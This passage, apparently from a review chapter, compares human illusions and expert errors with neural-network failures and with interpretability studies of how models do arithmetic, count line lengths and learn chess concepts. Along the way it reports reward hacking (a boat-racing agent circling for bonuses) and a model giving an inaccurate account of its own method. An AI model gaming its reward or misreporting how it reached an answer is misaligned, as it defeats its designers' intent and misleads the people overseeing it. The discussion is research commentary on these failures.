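On this account, the illusion is an error on an unfamiliar input, because the viewer has seen many corners but few flat drawings that resemble them. People who grow up among few rectangular buildings should then be less affected. Marshall Segall, Donald Campbell and Melville Herskovits tested this in more than a dozen societies and published the results in 1966. American students saw the lines as equal only when the one with arrowheads was about a fifth longer, while San foragers in the Kalahari hardly experienced the illusion.

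Later evidence makes it doubtful that people learn the assumption from buildings. In 2015 Tapan Gandhi and colleagues tested nine children who had been blind from early life, and the children saw the illusion soon after surgery gave them sight. The assumption could still explain the illusion if it were inherited, because it would then come from the history of the species rather than from a person's own experience.

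A more basic objection is that the illusion persists even when the figure is familiar. Someone who has seen it in textbooks for thirty years and measured the lines with a ruler still sees one as longer. Practice can shrink the effect, but knowing the answer doesn't remove it. A defender can fairly reply that a few hundred drawings count for little against a lifetime of seeing real corners, but this changes the explanation. The error now persists because the visual system constantly applies a rule that normally works well, and the odd drawing shows how the system ordinarily works. In that respect the illusion is closer to KataGo's supposed way of counting liberties than to a glitch token.

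### The gull chick and the red rod

A newly hatched herring gull pecks at the red spot on its parent's yellow bill, and the parent brings up food. In experiments published in 1950, Niko Tinbergen and Albert Perdeck held models in front of chicks and counted the pecks. The chicks' response depended heavily on the bill and very little on the shape of the head. A thin red rod with three white bands near the tip looked nothing like a gull, yet the chicks pecked at it about a quarter more often than at a realistic model of a gull's head. Biologists call such an object a supernormal stimulus, because it provokes a stronger response than the natural one.

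The painted rod that gull chicks peck at is a good match for images and prompts that a search has pushed beyond anything natural. A rule such as "peck at something thin and red with strong contrast" works in a nest, where the only such thing is a parent's bill. Nothing in gulls' history penalised pecking at painted rods. Each reading describes part of the case, because the chick uses the same rule for real bills and the rod lies outside the conditions that shaped the rule.

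Experience seems to narrow the rule. Jack Hailman, who studied laughing gulls in the 1960s, found that chicks that had spent about a week in the nest were choosier than new hatchlings and preferred models that looked like their parents. The hatchlings' mistake is thus partly due to inexperience, unlike the Müller-Lyer illusion.

### How many animals did Moses take?

Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson reported the Moses illusion in 1981. They asked people, "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" About four in five answered "two", although they knew the ark was Noah's. They had read the question aloud, so they had not skipped the name. People notice the mistake if the name is Nixon.

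The usual explanation is that readers check a question only roughly against what they remember. Moses is close enough to Noah to pass, since both are biblical figures with stories about water. In 1991 Lynne Reder and Gayle Kusbit found that catching such errors was harder for people than ignoring them and answering the intended question. Rough checking is normally useful because speakers often get a name slightly wrong and still want an answer.

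In the Moses illusion, readers asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark often answer "two," overlooking that it was Noah's ark. This resembles the way language models recover a request from the damaged text of a machine-generated prompt. It is a poor match for glitch tokens, because a reader who says "Moses" aloud and still makes the error has processed the word well enough to repeat it, while the model can't repeat a glitch token.

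### A familiar checkmate

In 1942 Abraham Luchins asked people to measure out quantities of water with three jugs. With jugs of 21, 127 and 3 units, they could get 100 by filling the largest, then pouring from it to fill the 21-unit jug once and the 3-unit jug twice (127 − 21 − 2 × 3 = 100). After several problems of this form, he gave them jugs of 23, 49 and 3 and a target of 20. The same method works (49 − 23 − 2 × 3), but so does 23 − 3, and most people missed the shortcut. The next problem had jugs of 28, 76 and 3 and a target of 25. The usual method gives 42, and many people called the problem insoluble, though 28 − 3 = 25. People who had not done the earlier problems solved it quickly. Psychologists call this tendency to stick with a practiced method the Einstellung effect, from a German word for a mental set.

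In *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet describe experiments with chess players that they published in 2008. They asked players to find the quickest win in a position that contained two. One was a "smothered mate", a five-move checkmate that all good players know. The other was less familiar but took three moves. In a second version, they moved one piece, which ruled out the familiar mate and left the shorter one.

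| Players | Standard deviations above the average player | Found the shorter mate with the familiar one present | Found it with the familiar one removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Masters | 5 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 4 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Masters | 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 2 | Not tested | 63% |
| Class B | 1 | Not tested | 13% |
| Class C | 0 | Not tested | 0% |

With the familiar mate on the board, International Masters did about as well as Class A players did without it, and Masters about as well as Class B. Bilalić and colleagues therefore put the cost at about three standard deviations, or 600 rating points. Under the usual rating formula, a player 600 points weaker than the opponent should average

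1 / (1 + 10^(600/400)) ≈ 0.03 points per game.

(The estimate is rough. Candidate Masters and Class C players both scored zero, which doesn't show how far the Candidate Masters had fallen.)

To find the cause, Bilalić and colleagues tracked the eye movements of new groups of Candidate Masters. Again, nobody found the shorter mate while the familiar one was available. The players said they were looking for a quicker solution, but their eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered for the mate they had already found. The researchers conclude that the first idea directs attention towards whatever fits it. They suggest that the same mechanism underlies many other biases, though they had tested it only in chess.

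Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, found a limit to the effect. They gave 17 experts and 17 club novices up to three minutes to choose the best move in each position. When the familiar-looking move was good but not the best, 8 of the 17 players in each group chose it. In three other positions the familiar-looking move was a blunder, and no expert chose it. Familiarity led some experts to miss a better move, but not to overlook a disaster. KataGo does overlook a disaster when it loses a ring of stones, and nobody has shown that a more familiar plan distracts it.

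### Performance and competence

In the chess and Moses experiments, people failed at something they were able to do. The masters could find the three-move mate, and the readers knew that the ark was Noah's. In the terms the linguist Noam Chomsky introduced in 1965, these were failures of performance, not competence.

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers who compare people with machines should distinguish what a system knows from how it performs as carefully as child psychologists do. Babies stare longer at a puppet show in which an object floats than at one in which it rests on a surface, so they may know something about gravity and drop their toys only because their hands are clumsy. Allowing for such limits can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees cannot pronounce English, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign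 language, and he learned some signs but never the grammar.

According to Firestone, a fair comparison either gives people and networks the same limits or allows for their different ones. Elsayed and colleagues had matched the senses with an imitation eye and the viewing time with brief exposures, and Zhou and Firestone had matched the response options. Experience also matters. Many networks label a picture of a cat with elephant skin "elephant", but when Robert Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on pictures whose texture didn't indicate the label, the networks used shape instead.

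Comparing people with networks fairly sometimes requires different images for each. Shimon Ullman and colleagues reported that people's ability to recognize a small piece of a photograph drops suddenly as the piece shrinks, while a network's accuracy declines gradually. They had chosen the pieces by testing people. When Christina Funke and colleagues chose pieces by testing a network, its accuracy also dropped suddenly.

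One difference remained in 2020 even after these allowances. Nine convolutional networks did little better than chance at deciding whether two simple shapes were the same. People needed six examples to learn one such problem, while the best network still failed after a million. Firestone took this as a deep difference between people and those networks. In 2023 Alexa Tartaglini and colleagues reported that some networks with broader earlier training could learn the relation and apply it to new kinds of shape. A difference that remains after a fair test may therefore come from a particular design or training method rather than apply to machines in general.

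The glitch-token failures look different by the same standard. A person asked to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp" sees the letters, whereas the model receives a single token with no letters in it. To match the conditions, an experimenter would have to show the person a code number whose entry is missing from the codebook, and nobody could spell the word from that. GlitchPatch made the opposite adjustment by giving the model tokens it could handle. Most of the failures then disappeared, so they were largely failures of performance.

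### An idealised human standard

*Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (Buckner, 2021) argues that critics judge neural networks against an inflated picture of human ability, a bias Buckner calls anthropofabulation. He takes the idea from animal research, where experimenters have tested children sitting on a caregiver's lap and chimpanzees with strangers behind Plexiglas, and then treated the results as comparable.

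Buckner disputes the criticism that adversarial examples show the networks' abilities to be fake. He argues that some of the networks' answers may be correct as judgements of what an image resembles. Young children and adult chimpanzees also struggle to distinguish what something resembles from what it appears to be, and the networks were never trained to do so. He adds that if the patterns behind these answers do predict the label in ordinary photographs, people may ignore them only because human eyesight is not good enough.

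Buckner's argument works better for evolved patterns and static than for the panda. Labeling a photograph of a panda "gibbon" is a mistake, however well the added pattern predicts gibbons in other images. Buckner also relies on Zhou and Firestone's results, which experiments by Dujmović and colleagues weakened.

Buckner makes a similar reply about reward hacking, in which a program collects its reward without doing what its designers intended. A program that OpenAI trained on a boat-racing game circled endlessly to pick up bonuses and never finished the race. Buckner compares it to *Fallout 4* players who spent twelve hours building and dismantling tens of thousands of copper statues because each one earned a few points. People don't conclude that these players misunderstood the game; instead, the designers change its rewards. He also mentions artificial sweeteners, which separate sweetness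 from calories, and academics who chase citation scores.

The causes match here. In each case, a signal that normally accompanies a goal appears without it, as the red rod appeared without the parent gull. But people excuse the players partly because the players know what the game is for and could explain it. The boat's circling provides no evidence of such understanding. The comparison still shows that chasing the wrong reward is not peculiar to machines. That is enough for Buckner's argument, since he says he isn't trying to prove that networks and people are deeply similar.

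*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes a related double standard. Linguists often dismiss people's grammatical slips as irrelevant to their knowledge of grammar, yet expect near-perfect scores from a model before crediting it with the same knowledge. Researchers could excuse or count both kinds of error, provided they test people and models under matched conditions.

### Different methods and missing abilities

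Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe two mistakes people can make in evaluating language models. One is to assume that a failed test always shows a missing ability, when something else about the test may have caused the failure. For instance, Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank asked models which of two sentences was better English, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". They also compared the probabilities that the models gave to the two sentences. The second method often made the models look more competent, because it did not require them to answer a question about grammar. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about tests of whether a model understands that someone can hold a false belief. A model without chat training may fail to answer in the required format but still give the right completion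 a higher probability than the wrong one.

The comparison with people can be unfair in the same way. One study found that people beat language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in nested sentences. Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received none of these. When he put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

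The other mistake, which Millière and Rathkopf call mechanistic chauvinism, is to treat an unfamiliar method as proof of incompetence. They argue that a model can add if its procedure is general enough to work on new numbers of every kind, even if no person uses that procedure. A table of memorised sums would not qualify, because it covers only the sums it contains.

A system could therefore use nonhuman concepts without that being a criticism of it. But the strange failures also bear on generality. If KataGo counts liberties with a running sum that breaks down on large rings, its method isn't general enough, and it isn't chauvinistic to object to that. It is harder to say how much failure is compatible with competence, since people who fall for the Moses illusion or miss a checkmate can still be competent. Millière and Rathkopf recommend looking inside the model to see whether the cause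 of a failure lies in the parts that produce its successes. For most of the failures in this field, nobody has yet done that in enough detail to tell.

### Where the analogies stop

People usually correct such errors on a second look. In a 1949 experiment that Bilalić and colleagues cite, Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman briefly showed people playing cards with the colours reversed. Many reported a black three of hearts as red, sometimes even after a full second, but with longer exposures people could name the cards correctly. A reader who hears the name Noah sees the mistake at once. Looking longer at the Müller-Lyer figure doesn't help, but a ruler lets a person judge the lines correctly, even though they still look unequal. An ordinary classifier gives the altered panda the same wrong label however many times it receives the picture. Part of this difference is a matter of performance, since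 such a classifier has no way to take a second look. But KataGo still lost most of its games to the ring attack when it could search ten million continuations.

Buckner notes that people can reject a picture as unusual or ambiguous. A classifier without a "none of these" label cannot do this, but it could spread its confidence over many labels. Instead, networks have given a single label more than 99% confidence for images of static.

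The biggest difference is how much control an attacker has. An illusion produces one kind of error. The Müller-Lyer figure, for example, can make a line look longer, but it can't make the line look like a different object. An attacker can make an ordinary network output almost any label with a change that people don't notice. So far no experiment has shown that kind of control over human perception, though experimenters cannot calculate an attack on a brain as they can on a network.

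Some glitch-token behaviour has no good human counterpart. People can copy an unfamiliar word letter by letter, and someone whose codebook lacked an entry would normally report that it was missing. GPT-3 sometimes came close to this when it replied that it had not heard. ChatGPT instead repeated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute" over many attempts, without indicating a problem. The nearest human case is deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that follows brain injury, in which a person may read "canary" aloud as "parrot". GPT-5's reply to the Abkhaz word for "population" resembles this, because it kept roughly the meaning and lost the form. But "distribute" has no known connection with the string it replaced. People also do not respond to an unreadable word with an insult, as GPT-3 did when asked to repeat "StreamerBot".

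## Unfamiliar methods behind correct answers

A strange mistake is only indirect evidence of a nonhuman method, because researchers have to infer the method from the wrong answer. Sometimes they can instead look inside a network while it answers ordinary questions correctly, and they may find a method there that no person uses. But according to the nonhuman-concepts reading, the odd method also causes the strange failures, and correct answers alone cannot establish that.

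### Adding by rotation

The clearest example comes from arithmetic. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to do addition that wraps around, as hours do on a clock. Each hour takes up 30 degrees of the clock face, so 8 is at 240 degrees and 7 is at 210. Adding them gives 450 degrees, which is one full turn plus 90 degrees, or 3 o'clock.

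Their network's clock had 113 numbers instead of 12. It learned from 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and eventually got nearly all the others right, so it had not simply memorised sums. Nanda and colleagues found that it converts each number into an angle and combines the angles using formulas from school trigonometry, such as

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*.

It does this on five dials at once. On a dial with frequency *k*, adding 1 turns the hand by *k*/113 of a circle, and the five frequencies are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If the dials count equally, each possible answer *c* to the sum *a* + *b* gets the score

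Σ cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113), summed over the five frequencies.

The right answer scores 5 because all five cosines equal 1. Using several dials helps separate it from other answers. On a single dial with frequency 1, the right answer would score 1 and the next number would score 0.998. On these five dials together, the right answer scores 5 and the next number scores about −2.

A formula of this kind accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores, but experiments that altered the network provide stronger evidence. Performance fell to chance when Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies, and improved slightly when they removed all the others. Few claims about the inside of a network have better support, though this network only adds. Networks also don't have to use this method for the task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural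 Networks* (2025) recounts that researchers got different circuits by changing the training settings.

It is less clear that the method is alien. Anyone who pictures a clock hand to work out the time seven hours after eight o'clock is adding by rotation, although with one dial and no cosines. A method can also look stranger than it is. Networks that learned wrap-around *multiplication* seemed to use every frequency at once, which suggested a messier and less intelligible procedure. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this appearance to the analysts' mathematical tool, which suited addition. Analysis with a tool suited to multiplication showed that the network was adding exponents.

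For example, in arithmetic that wraps around at 7, the first six powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. Since 2 is the second power and 6 is the third, their product is the fifth power (2 + 3 = 5), which is 5. Ordinary multiplication gives 12, which also wraps around to 5. Engineers with slide rules multiplied in a similar way for centuries, by adding logarithms.

### Numbers on a helix

Language models learn arithmetic from text. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how three models add two numbers from 0 to 99. Llama3.1-8B got 98% of the sums right, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia-6.9B 77.2%. All three represent a number partly as a position along a line and partly as angles on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this representation a helix, because a line combined with a circle makes a spiral.

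They propose that the models add by turning the dials. To add 36 and 59 on the dial that repeats every 10, a model starts at 216 degrees, the position of 36, and turns by 324 degrees, the angle for 59. The total is 540 degrees, which is the same position as 180 degrees and stands for 5. On the dial that repeats every 100, the angles are 129.6 and 212.4 degrees, and their total of 342 degrees stands for 95.

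To check that the models use the helix, the researchers changed the internal state in the middle of a sum. In a problem such as 20 + 59, they replaced GPT-J's state at the first number with the helix for 36 and measured how much the score for 95 (36 + 59) rose. Over 100 pairs of problems, the average rise was 7.2 at the best layer. Copying the complete state from the other problem gave 8.3, and a polynomial curve with as many terms as the helix gave only 3.1. Removing the helix from the state did about as much damage as removing the whole state. A control helix, fitted to the numbers in random order, had no such effect.

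This is good evidence that the models store numbers on a helix and use it to add, but weaker evidence that they add *by rotation*. In all three models, the state at the end of the problem matches the helix for the sum, but it would also match if the model had found the sum another way and then stored it on the helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark tried to rule this out by studying what individual layers, attention heads and neurons do, but only in GPT-J. They mention a rival account from Nikankin and colleagues, that models add using many separate rules of thumb instead of one procedure. The helix also did worse than a generic summary of the state on some other tasks, including whole-number division and multiplying by 1.5.

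### Two routes to 95

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the same sum through Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a substitute for part of the model out of features that people can label, worked out which features influenced which others, and tested the resulting explanations by changing features in the real model.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by two parallel routes. One estimates that a number near 36 plus a number near 60 is near 92. The other finds only the last digit, using something like an addition-table entry in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The model combines the two results to get 95.

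This may fit with the helix. Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on a dial that repeats every 100, so a slightly imprecise reading would give a rough total, and the dial that repeats every 10 would supply the last digit. But nobody has shown that Haiku works this way, and Kantamneni and Tegmark examined three other models.

The best test of the last-digit route came from text that doesn't look like arithmetic. To predict the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model can add 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded, and get 1995. The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was active just before the model predicted the year. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the feature for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the prediction changed to 1998, as it should if the feature supplies the last digit. The same feature was active in a table of astronomical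 observations, where the model had to work out when a measurement would end. So the lookup isn't limited to explicit arithmetic problems, although this experiment doesn't test the approximate route.

Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are the successes, and even in those, they say, they captured only a small part of what the model does.

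They also asked Haiku how it had got 95. It said it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. That is the method taught in schools, but it doesn't match the routes they had traced. They think the model learned to explain sums from explanations in its training text, but learned to do sums through whatever adjustments improved its predictions.

### What people can report about their own methods

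People often can't describe their own methods either, so this mismatch need not be a sign of something alien. The philosopher Michael Polanyi pointed out in the 1960s that we can recognise a familiar face among a million others but usually can't say how we do it. In an arithmetic experiment that Robert Siegler and Elsbeth Stern reported in 1998, schoolchildren solved problems such as 18 + 24 − 24. Many began to answer too quickly to have both added and subtracted, but still said that they had.

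The model must therefore be compared with what people actually do, which may be quite different from the method they learned at school. The two routes then seem less foreign, because many people know the one-digit addition table by heart, as Lindsey and colleagues note, and many would estimate 36 + 59 as a little under 100. In 1991, Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen described a patient who could no longer do exact sums after brain damage but could still reject answers that were far too large. This suggests that people also have an approximate route partly separate from the exact one.

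A difference between a model's method of addition and the one taught in school is weak evidence that the model's method is nonhuman. To show that it is nonhuman, researchers would need an account of unconscious human arithmetic as detailed as their account of the model's, and they don't have one. Brains and language models may still add differently. A person can work through a long sum on paper one column at a time, and nobody has found the model's method in a human brain.

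### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Chess allows a more direct test because researchers can extract a concept from a machine and see whether people can learn it. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without training on human games. Yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be predicted accurately from the activity in its network. This counts against the idea that self-play produces wholly alien concepts, though a concept can be predictable from a network's activity without the network using it.

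Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for what people *don't* already know. They treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity. When AlphaZero chooses a move, it compares possible continuations, so they took the continuation it preferred and a worse one and looked for the simplest direction **v** that favours the preferred one at every step *t*:

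minimise ‖**v**‖₁, subject to **v** · **z**⁺ₜ ≥ **v** · **z**⁻ₜ for every *t*

Here **z**⁺ₜ and **z**⁻ₜ are the network's activity in the better and worse continuations. Minimising ‖**v**‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in **v**, makes most of those numbers zero.

They then filtered the candidate concepts. Each had to be teachable, meaning that an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could study examples of it and improve on new ones. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. Each also had to be novel, meaning that patterns from AlphaZero's own games captured it better than patterns from human games. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

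Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of the concepts, saw AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
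| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The total score rose from 13 of 52 (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

The gain is encouraging, but it's hard to say what the grandmasters learned. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is tiny and that seeing the solutions may have prompted the players to look for less natural moves. They think this is unlikely because grandmasters search for such moves all the time. A better test would have been to also give each grandmaster new puzzles based on concepts they had not studied. A gain on those would have suggested that they had learned something general about AlphaZero's style. The researchers used a comparable control when they taught the weaker version of AlphaZero, but not with people.

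In one puzzle illustrating the concepts, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero moved it to the same square by way of another, because the detour provoked Black into advancing a pawn. That advance weakened Black's king and later made it worthwhile for White to give up the queen for a bishop and a knight. Strong players know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but they wouldn't normally combine the two in such a position. Schut and colleagues conjecture that people have fixed habits about which ideas matter in which positions, and that AlphaZero doesn't share them.

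These concepts may be alien in the sense that no human player had them, but if "alien" means that people *couldn't* have them, successfully teaching a concept shows that it isn't alien. The study is poor evidence of how common unlearnable concepts are, because its teachability filter was designed to remove concepts that even another version of AlphaZero couldn't pick up. Agreement on a few puzzles also doesn't show that a grandmaster has acquired AlphaZero's concept, since a different concept could fit the same puzzles, as green and grue fit the same observations.

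### Tracing a failure to an ordinary mechanism

Unfamiliar methods and strange failures support each other as evidence of nonhuman thinking only if the same mechanism produces both. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) found such a mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku by studying how it predicts where lines will end in text with a fixed maximum line length. Unlike a person, who can see the margin, the model receives only tokens, so it has to count characters. It does this roughly by multiplying the number of tokens since the last line break by an average token length, then correcting for longer or shorter tokens.

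In one example, the limit was 50 characters and the line had reached 42. Counting the space before it, the word "tin" would bring the line to 46 and fit, but "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model predicted a line break instead. When Gurnee and colleagues changed the model's internal character count, its line-break prediction changed too.

Gurnee and colleagues then checked what else the parts that do the counting respond to. In records of changes to computer code, these parts also respond to the marker "@@", after which it can make sense to restart the count. The researchers inserted "@@" into the sentence about aluminum without changing the length of the line. The marker interfered with the counting parts and disrupted the prediction of a line break. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried disrupted the prediction only moderately. The few that disrupted it severely mostly looked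 like code or punctuation that separates text, and pairs that interfered more with the counting parts tended to disrupt the prediction more.

A human reader would be unlikely to misjudge a line's width because it contained two @ signs, so this failure is strange, though small. It comes from the same mechanism that counts ordinary lines correctly, as the nonhuman-concepts reading requires. The unfamiliar-input reading is also partly right, since "@@" is common in records of code but rare in prose. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model misapplies an expectation that is useful elsewhere. They compare this with the Müller-Lyer illusion but do not claim that the causes are the same. The method also has some parallels in biology. The features that represent the count resemble place cells, which fire when an animal is in a particular location, and they become less precise for larger counts,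 as animals' number sense does.

Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku declines by default to answer questions about people, but features for known names suppress that refusal. This helps the model answer when asked which sport Michael Jordan played. The same mechanism contributed to a false answer when they asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. His name was familiar enough to weaken the refusal, and the model named a famous paper that he didn't write. When they strongly suppressed the features for known names, the model eventually declined to answer. People also mistake familiarity for knowledge, so this error isn't very strange.

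Such traces are still rare. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) warns that an account of how a model gets a task right may not explain why it sometimes gets it wrong, and that some accounts leave out the error an investigator wants to understand. A model may also fail because its usual mechanism is sometimes too weak. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) proposes this explanation for a model that can name Dodge as the maker of the Bluesmobile but sometimes answers with the film in which the car appears. If so, the error comes from a competing association and reveals little about how the model finds the right answer.

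Most successful explanations of this kind also concern narrow tasks with fixed inputs (*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, 2026). For altered photographs, the nearest equivalent is evidence that non-robust features help with ordinary images, but that evidence came from training new networks, not from tracing a mechanism inside one. There seems to be no published trace for " SolidGoldMagikarp" or KataGo's rings as complete as the one for "@@".
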